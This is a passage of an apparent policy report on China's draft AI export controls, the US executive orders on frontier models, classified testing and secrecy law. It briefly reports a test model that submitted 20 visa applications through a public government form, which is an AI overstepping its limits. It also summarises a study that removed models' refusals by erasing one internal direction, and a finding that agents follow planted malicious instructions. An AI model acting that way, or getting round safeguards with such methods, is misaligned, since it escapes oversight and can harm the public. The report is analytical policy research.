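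On November 2, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The ministries tend to take months to finalize a draft. They published their previous draft in January 2025 and the final version on July 15. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, the final version added controls on battery and gallium technologies and lifted controls on some traditional building techniques. At the same pace, the AI controls would become final around the end of April 2027, and the registration duty would last until they took effect.

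### Prohibited and restricted technology

Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies and cannot get one for prohibited technologies. They can export unlisted technologies freely. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the export of the other 26.

An exporter of restricted technology normally applies to the commerce department of its province. That department reviews the trade side of the deal, and the provincial science department reviews the technical side. They have 30 working days to complete the review. If they approve, the exporter gets a letter of intent, which it needs before it can begin substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer. It receives the licence after it submits the signed contract.

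Adding a technology to the restricted list can give the Chinese government the power to block a sale. In August 2020 the ministries added content-recommendation algorithms while ByteDance was negotiating a sale of TikTok's American business under pressure from President Trump. ByteDance then needed Chinese permission to sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm, the most valuable part of the app.

The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Rong (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine South Reviews, that the ban would also cover large models trained on China's "core data" (the most sensitive category in its data security law) and high-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The draft would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws and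 the core technology of frontier models.

### Which models meet the tests

By Rong's account, the core technology of a large model is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights);
- its capability is at a globally leading level, meaning a top-10 ranking.

Training on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data, also brings a model under the restrictions.

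DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and falls short of the size test, but Rong places it in the world's top 10, which is enough on its own. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 meets the size test, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*. Both would count as restricted technology if their developers had kept the weights private.

The compute test may matter less than it appears to, because many Chinese models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek's older V3 model has 671 billion parameters but applies only 37 billion of them to each token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six operations per active parameter per token:

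6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need more than 300 trillion training tokens to reach it, over 20 times as many as V3 was trained on. The other two tests will probably determine whether most models built this way are covered.

Size is much easier to check than rank, since anyone with the file can count the parameters. A ranking depends on who compiles it and when. A developer can't be sure where its model will rank before finishing it, and a model that is tenth in March may be fifteenth by June without having changed. Using rank makes some sense if the aim is to control only what foreigners can't get elsewhere, but it makes releases difficult to plan.

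### Whether posting weights is an export

The announcement exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. DeepSeek has posted V4-Pro's complete weights on Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence, so Rong concludes that the new rules will not really restrict it, and says the same of the open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which also has more than 2 trillion parameters, is closed and therefore not exempt.

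That exclusion doesn't specify what happens when a developer first posts restricted weights. The spokesperson said, in remarks Xinhua also carried, that open-sourcing AI technology is one of several kinds of export that would qualify for automatic licences or similar easing, so companies could basically export as soon as they had reported. The first upload is therefore an export and needs a licence, which the company should get without a review of the merits. Once the weights are public, the rules no longer apply to them. Under the American exclusion for published material, by contrast, the upload needs no licence.

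The spokesperson also said that under the draft, the test for other ways of reaching foreign users would be whether restricted technology leaves China.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
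| First public release of the weights | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Deployment on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Deployment on a foreign customer's servers | Export, with an ordinary licence |

This is almost the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which cut off foreigners' use of two hosted models.

Automatic licences are not available for prohibited technology, and the draft's prohibition could cover more than its drafters intend. A strong general-purpose model can find flaws in a program, which is a restricted capability, and may also be able to write code that attacks the program. If officials decided that such a model was itself "malicious code generation technology", its developer could not lawfully publish the weights. In explaining the draft, the spokesperson did not say how a general-purpose model would be classified.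 Researchers had a similar complaint about the Wassenaar control on intrusion software.

### How companies and lawyers have responded

Developers seem to have treated a public release as something to register. An MIT licence lets people abroad use a Chinese company's technology, which fits the wording on licensing, although the form's questions about recipient and price make little sense for a free download. On October 22 a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The weights of another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, were also public by that date, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), so the announcement of the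 draft controls did not stop open releases.

Outside advisers have focused more on paperwork and company deals. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stresses that registration applies immediately, even to exports in progress, but that an export control is not a ban in most cases. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW Law Firm, says the duty goes beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect investments, intellectual property transactions and corporate deals.

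The Manus case explains much of this interest in deals. The start-up became famous in early 2025 for an AI agent developed in China. It moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August Manus said it had ended the deal. Rong thinks the affair pushed the government towards the new controls. The registration duty applies when a foreign party takes control of a technology's owner, so a start-up that tried a similar sale now would have to tell the ministry beforehand.

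### What researchers can do with a copy

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines open weights as free to download, use and modify. A researcher who has downloaded a model needs no account or contract and doesn't need anyone's permission to publish. The downloaded copy doesn't change, so another team can repeat an experiment years after the developer has replaced the model.

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues used this freedom to study why chat models refuse harmful requests. They compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts and found that refusal depended largely on a single direction in that activity. When they erased the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing. They showed this in 13 open-weight models, six from the Chinese developers Alibaba and 01.AI. They could not have run the experiment through an ordinary API.

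Governments also benefit from open weights. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek models, which found that agents running on the most secure of them were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. DeepSeek had no say in the tests or the publication. In June 2026, by contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to Anthropic's models partway through an evaluation.

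A contract with a developer can give a researcher deeper access than downloading the model's weights, but the developer chooses who gets a contract and can let it lapse. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, outsiders would lose the only kind of access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

The draft leaves that access in place but gives officials a convenient way to remove it. They could stop issuing automatic licences for open releases without adding any technology to the catalogue. Existing copies would remain in use, but researchers would be studying older and older models. As under the American order, researchers could not apply for a licence themselves.

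The practical loss would be limited because few laboratories can run the largest models. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone take up 800 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of ten Nvidia H100 chips. The largest model in the refusal study had 72 billion parameters. Models of that size would usually fall below all three of the draft's thresholds, so most academic work could continue. The control would affect studies of the strongest models, where new dangerous abilities are likely to appear first.

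A Chinese developer that sent weights to a trusted evaluator in London before release would be exporting them. The spokesperson listed joint research and development using foreign resources among the cases for automatic licences, and a safety evaluation might qualify. If it didn't, the developer would need an ordinary licence to share the weights with the evaluator, even though it would need only an automatic licence to publish them.

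### The security case for a control

The refusal study also supports the case for export controls, because criminals could remove a model's refusals as the researchers did, by erasing one direction. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that anyone with enough computing power can use open weights however they like, including for cyberattacks. The spokesperson argued that malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that it would endanger everyone if terrorists or other non-state groups obtained it. Since nobody can recall published weights, a government that wants to prevent such misuse has to act before they are published.

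This is a good argument for reviewing some releases, but it fits the draft poorly. An export control restricts only what leaves the country, and a gang in Shenzhen can do as much damage with a downloaded model as one in Manila. The draft also makes the widest possible transfer one of the easiest to license. A developer would face an ordinary review to install a restricted model on a single foreign bank's servers, but not to release the same model to the whole world.

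The arrangement makes more sense as industrial policy. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts say the catalogue protects national security and prevents the outflow of core technologies. Open releases also win Chinese companies users abroad, so a government might reasonably want to stop Meta from buying a developer while letting Meta's engineers download that developer's models. But Webster warned in August against assuming that Beijing had settled on openness. Xi Jinping had called in a July speech for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable, and Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

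China's decision on the draft controls matters to American officials. An American control on a hosted model achieves little if foreigners can download a comparable model, as Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with Kimi K2.7 suggested, and only the Chinese government can stop a Chinese developer from posting the weights of such a model.

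## The American presidential orders of 2023 and 2026 on frontier models

Two American presidents have signed orders meant to show the government what frontier models can do before the public gets them, and both orders treat the models as a security matter. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required developers to report on their largest training runs, and it mostly collected documents. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. On June 2, 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government early access to the models themselves. Participation is formally voluntary, but since he signed the order, officials have delayed one major release and reportedly decided who got other models first.

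### A Korean War statute

An American president can impose duties on private companies by executive order only if a statute allows it. Biden's lawyers chose the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law best known for letting the government move its own orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue. The 2023 order relied on section 705, which allows the president to demand information, by regulation, subpoena or other means, to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both.

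Critics, mostly Republicans, argued that Congress had meant this power for surveys of industrial capacity and that Biden was using it to supervise a commercial technology in peacetime. The Commerce Department answered that the armed forces would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. That is a good reason to ask how a company guards its weights. Its connection to whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a pathogen is less obvious, although defence against biological attack is also a military concern. No court ever ruled on whether the power covered this use.

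The Act also barred the government from publishing information that a company asked to keep confidential, unless the president found that withholding it was against the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully disclosed it without that finding risked the same penalties as a company that refused to answer. Outside researchers therefore had almost no chance of reading the reports.

### The models that Biden's order covered

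The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that were useful in a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A developer could not escape the definition by adding safeguards. This was sensible, since Arditi and colleagues later showed that someone with a model's weights can easily remove its refusals.

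Until Commerce wrote a more technical definition, the duty to report applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Meta's Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024, was among the largest models of its time with a published training record. Its biggest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

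6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is less than 40% of the general threshold. The biological threshold was far easier to cross. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, was trained with about ten times the threshold amount of computing power.

The general threshold still mattered because the duty extended to companies that only intended to train a model above it. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the work from theft, who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. But the order set no standard that a model had to meet, so Commerce could not use it to stop a release even if a developer reported an alarming test result.

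### What Commerce collected

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report information, especially safety test results. Commerce later described this first round as a pilot survey. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring developers to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. It expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

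Commerce had not finalised the rule when Trump rescinded the order. A proposal that cloud companies identify foreign customers who rented computers to train large models was also unfinished. In under 15 months, the compulsory part of the order seems to have produced one round of answers, none of which Commerce published. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned anything that changed a decision.

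The order's public results came from two bodies in the Commerce Department. One studied open-weight models and recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor their risks but not yet restrict the models. The other, the new AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out some frontier developers.

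Biden had also called for classified testing before Trump adopted it. Biden's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which carried out a section of his 2023 order, required the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could assist cyberattacks. The AI Safety Institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release. Trump's order relies mainly on the classified cyber tests and gives the institute's successor, CAISI, a much smaller role.

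### The classified benchmark

The 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way of scoring them. In a cyber benchmark, testers might give a model 100 programs with known flaws and count how many it breaks into. The agencies also had to choose a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA determines which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in the lead on evaluating commercial AI.

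There are good reasons to keep such a test secret. The best tasks might use unpatched flaws or reveal the NSA's own methods. Public tasks would also end up in training data, and a model could then score well by memorizing the answers. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the test and the threshold are sound. Developers also can't work out in advance whether their own model is covered, so they have to ask the government.

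The benchmark also covers far less than Biden's definition did. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the NSA's threshold even if it could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent or was unusually good at deceiving its overseers.

| | Order of 2023 | Order of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's position | Legal duty under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary participation |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Above a classified level of cyber capability |
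| What officials receive | Plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Who decides on coverage | Commerce, by a published technical test | The director of the NSA |
| What researchers may see | Nothing that a company has asked to keep confidential, without a presidential finding | Assessments that officials share "as appropriate" |

The last entry comes from a clause that provides for "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The clause allows officials to share assessments but does not require them to. It does not define "researchers" or specify whether a university team would need security clearances to read an assessment. Another clause states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a team whose request for an assessment goes unanswered cannot sue under the order.

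### Thirty days, and then the trusted partners

The order also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The period runs up to the release to partners, although Breaking Defense (2026) described it as 30 days before publication. The order sets no date for public release.

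The developer and the government are supposed to choose the partners together. Early access gives defenders time to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers can use the same model to find them. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need covered models. A separate clearinghouse led by the Treasury is meant to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. The order names the AI industry and infrastructure operators as collaborators but does not explicitly include independent security researchers. The Congressional Research Service also found it unclear how the government would pay for the clearinghouse, since the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it.

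The NSA is an awkward examiner because it both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so a model that is dangerous in other hands could be very useful to it. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum to speed up the use of frontier models by national security staff. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a developer's model, along with confidentiality and protection against insider threats, but it leaves the agencies to write those limits. The Congressional Research Service adds that a government store of sensitive details about several leading models would attract spies.

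The order assured developers that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later Commerce imposed its export controls on Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of this promise. That seems right politically, but the promise was legally narrow. It limits how anyone may read that one section, and the order expressly preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including those Commerce had relied on.

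### From GPT-5.6 to an unpublished framework

OpenAI was the first developer to change a release under the new arrangements, before the agencies had finished designing them. When it announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the company said the government had asked it to start with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the episode that officials were making a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

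Nine days later CNBC went further, citing two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Under a scheme called Gold Eagle, the government reportedly now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

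The two accounts could both be true, since a company may be free to stay out of the scheme yet need officials to approve its partners once it has joined. OpenAI's announcement is better evidence than CNBC's anonymous sources, but it shows only that officials knew who the partners were and had asked for the limit, not that they rejected anyone.

The framework was finished by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that this had not changed by September 10. On October 13, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether it prevented developers from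 sharing models with other governments. There have been no reports since then that the framework has been published.

A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the document. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read it, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. This omission is strange because officials can stop an open-weight model from spreading only in the weeks before its release. A small developer that wants to cooperate doesn't know what the government expects of it.

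### The request to keep models from British testers

Because the framework was secret, it was hard to tell why Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute at the start of September. On September 24 Politico reported a likely reason: the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The companies declined to comment, but Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 had mentioned working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners.

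A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. One was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and the other was that the developers were "American companies". The official added that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

The first reason has some force. If a model can find thousands of flaws in government software, every additional user before the repairs adds some risk. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) also quotes Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, warning that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. But testers who use a model through an API don't hold its weights, and Britain is one of the United States' closest intelligence partners. The official's account of the policy is also hard to reconcile with events in June, when the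 institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. American testers may have gone first on that occasion, but no public document establishes this.

On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its position. According to Butcher's summary, the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied privately. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. Neither account names a model the institute has received since.

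Even a full reversal of the restriction would leave the institute with no legal right to test American models. It would still depend on developers volunteering and the White House not objecting. Officials imposed and lifted the restriction without publishing a decision that anyone could challenge. Shutting the institute out also removes a check on the American tests, because two teams working separately are more likely than one to notice a weakness.

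### What CAISI still publishes

CAISI, the other body that might inform the public, has a mixed record. In November and December 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published the results of their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. One complaint since then is that CAISI stopped publishing.

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, and in July 2026 it and the UK's AI Security Institute issued a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The joint assessment came out weeks after the June export order had interrupted the British institute's work on Anthropic's models, and two months before the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute. The two bodies could therefore still work together and publish the result after the export order.

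The Kimi K3 assessment is little guide to whether CAISI would publish a damaging finding about an unreleased American model. CAISI can test Chinese models with published weights without a contract, whereas American developers attach conditions to early access. When CAISI's researchers examined Fable 5's safeguards in June, the public learned their opinion from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a favourable one. Executive Order 14409 makes CAISI less likely to publish a damaging finding, because it provides for appropriate nondisclosure requirements when developers give access.

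Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers it too small for reliable, systematic assessments. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress define each agency's role by statute and give CAISI the lead on evaluation. Outsiders would probably learn more under that arrangement, because a standards agency is more likely than the NSA to publish its methods.

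### Whether this is licensing

A licence is ordinarily a permission without which an activity is illegal. No law makes it illegal to release a covered frontier model without the NSA's consent, and the White House has always described the scheme as voluntary, including in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The final order was much narrower than a draft Trump rejected on May 21, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

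Its defenders can also point to speed. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to approval in 12 days, far less than the 90 days the Commerce Department once had for a first decision on an encryption licence. Developers had also restricted models for safety without help from officials, as Anthropic did in April when it chose Mythos's first users itself.

The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. But it argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It also argues that the June controls on Anthropic work as a threat against anyone who declines. Kessler's July testimony about the "tools at our disposal" and Sacks's account of how the June order came about are both good evidence of that threat.

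The case for calling this licensing seems strong for OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their models on servers they control and would lose enormous sums in another shutdown. It is weaker for everyone else. The scheme gives officials no leverage over Moonshot AI, and they cannot withhold a model whose developer has already posted its weights. Third Way worries that companies can leave a voluntary review whenever they like, the opposite of the Center for American Progress's concern, and wants vetting to be mandatory. Ropes & Gray's early judgement that the order's mechanisms "could harden into de facto compliance expectations" has held up better than either extreme.

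Developers might be better off under a formal licensing law, which would normally publish its criteria, set deadlines and let a rejected applicant go to court. An informal request offers none of these protections. The Center for American Progress imagines a White House that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or that holds back one company's model while a competitor's goes ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did, because the framework and the selection criteria are secret.

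### A reporting duty without a stated penalty

On September 29, Trump unveiled another executive order and an accord with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The vice president said they reflected a preference for working with the industry over regulating it. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, handles much of the follow-up.

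In the task force's first case, Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, 19 in August and one in May. The department had processed none of them. The next day the task force declared that all AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, and described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the statement included no enforcement mechanism or penalties.

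A task force probably cannot create a legal duty by announcing one. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act could require companies to answer and penalize them for refusing, but Trump stopped using it for AI when he rescinded Biden's order. Lawyers could still dispute whether an escaped test model is an industrial-base matter, as they did in 2023. For now, the companies' main reason to comply is probably the same as their reason to accept a limited preview.

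The task force adopted its charter on October 15. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027. The president's science advisers will write a report for the task force on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. This brings back biology and loss of control, which Biden's definition covered and the NSA's benchmark leaves out. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build the system through which developers report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

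In November the task force discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered attacks against them. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, points out that the federal law that supports the sharing of cyber-threat information is due to expire in December. The 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits over what they share and exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests. Without it, a hospital's lawyers would have more reason to advise against reporting an attack. Britain has the same aim and plans to amend a cybersecurity bill to tighten the reporting duties of companies that run critical infrastructure.

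### Proposals to open up the process

The most detailed plan for repairing the June order is the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu. Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. The plan would keep the classified benchmark but add federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff who do classified work, and their contracts restrict outside business, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would test. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that another assessor would require more time and money, but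 thinks the existing contracts and facilities make this manageable.

The plan would separate the assessors from the AI companies but not from the government. Many of these centres get most of their funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to tell their sponsor that its benchmark was poor. Their findings could also stay classified, and independent researchers would then know only that a second team had done a review.

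Liu's other proposal would help outsiders more directly. The standards agency NIST would consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A hospital network or a university security laboratory could then see what it needed to qualify, and could complain if officials chose a less qualified applicant. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark. This seems the easiest of the reforms to adopt, and it would make the favouritism that the Center for American Progress fears harder to hide.

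The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Unlike Liu's plan, this would deal with the threat that makes the voluntary scheme effective, because the same safeguards would apply whichever law officials used.

The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, has pressed for independent oversight of AI in the security agencies. In 2024 Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union proposed the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model. Their proposal concerned agencies' use of AI on people rather than tests of new models, but the design would suit a classified benchmark well. The board's members can read secret files and publish their conclusions. In 2014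 the board reported that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis and had done little to stop terrorism, and Congress ended the programme the following year. A similar board could examine the NSA's threshold and tell the public whether it was reasonable without revealing the test questions. It would need better protection than the original, which lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump removed its three Democratic members.

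## Secrecy law for nuclear weapons, inventions and cryptography

The NSA can lawfully keep its benchmark of hacking abilities secret because the government built it. A company's model and a professor's paper about that model both originate outside the government, and American law gives officials only a few ways to make such information secret. The main ones date from the early Cold War.

### What officials can classify

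Presidents set the ordinary rules for classification by executive order. The current one, Executive Order 13526, dates from 2009. Its text in the White House archive sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with the proper authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The subject must be on a list that includes intelligence methods and scientific matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause.

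The second condition protects most of what an AI developer knows from classification. Anthropic owns the weights of its models, and the government doesn't acquire them by trying a model for 30 days under the 2026 order. Under similar federal rules for contractors, something a contractor develops can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already seen, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. A version of Claude that the Pentagon paid for and trained on classified files could therefore be classified, while the public version stayed unclassified.

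A government test result is the easiest thing to classify because the government produced it. If NSA staff run 100 attacks with a model and 40 succeed, the NSA can classify that result even though it describes a commercial product. Only cleared staff at the developer could then see it, and they could not share it with customers or an outside evaluator such as METR.

Suppose a researcher in Michigan with an ordinary API account finds the same weakness without government money or secret information. The order does not let the NSA classify her finding, even if the agency already has an identical one in its files, so she can publish it. If she had done the work under a federal contract, the agency might be able to stop her.

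### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act has no such ownership condition. It defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of "special nuclear material" such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy. Only data that officials have removed from the category is exempt. Lawyers call this information "born secret", because a physicist's new idea for a bomb meets the definition as soon as she has it. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes the original Act of 1946 and its 1954 replacement as the only American statutes to have established a programme to restrict the spread of information.

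The definition also applies whether or not a person had the idea. A model trained without classified files could in principle work out a weapon design from published physics, and its answer would seem to be Restricted Data. It is much less clear whether the model's weights would also be Restricted Data, and no court has ruled on this. Read literally, "all data concerning" weapon design might cover any model able to produce such an answer, including one with millions of users.

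The immediate problem for safety researchers is that they cannot easily check a model's answer about nuclear weapons, because the people who know whether it is right have security clearances and cannot say. A researcher who publishes a transcript to show that a safeguard failed might be revealing a real secret or harmless nonsense, and the only lawful way to find out is to ask the government.

### The hydrogen bomb article

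The government tested the Act against the press in 1979. *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, had commissioned Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland was a freelance writer who had taken five undergraduate science courses and had no security clearance. He spent six months reading, touring weapons plants and interviewing employees, mostly with the Energy Department's permission, and pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works.

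According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the magazine sent the Energy Department a copy of an article in February and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued.

The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information. Warren disagreed, partly because Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, swore that some of the article's concepts were not in the public literature. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one faster by letting it avoid approaches that don't work.

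He relied mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk" between two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He offered the parties a panel of mediators, and when that failed he issued a preliminary injunction, the first of its kind against a publication as far as he knew.

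The government's lawsuit also helped to reveal the secret. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that the government's sworn statements had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct. Morland had worked out the design himself, but nobody could have deduced from unclassified sources that it was right. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where officials had mistakenly put it. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, that set out his own design. The government then gave up trying to block the article. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal of the appeal on October 1, and the article appeared in the November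 issue.

No higher court therefore decided whether the Act's ban on publication is constitutional. Warren also wrote that he would have granted the injunction without any statute, because the harm would be direct, immediate and irreparable. On that view, the government could ask a judge to stop a paper describing how a model had designed a pathogen, although biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. But one trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges, and the government would have a much harder case without a specific statute. Warren called the existence of one the "most vital difference" between the magazine's case and that of the Pentagon Papers, whose publication the Supreme Court had refused to stop.

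### Secrecy orders on inventions

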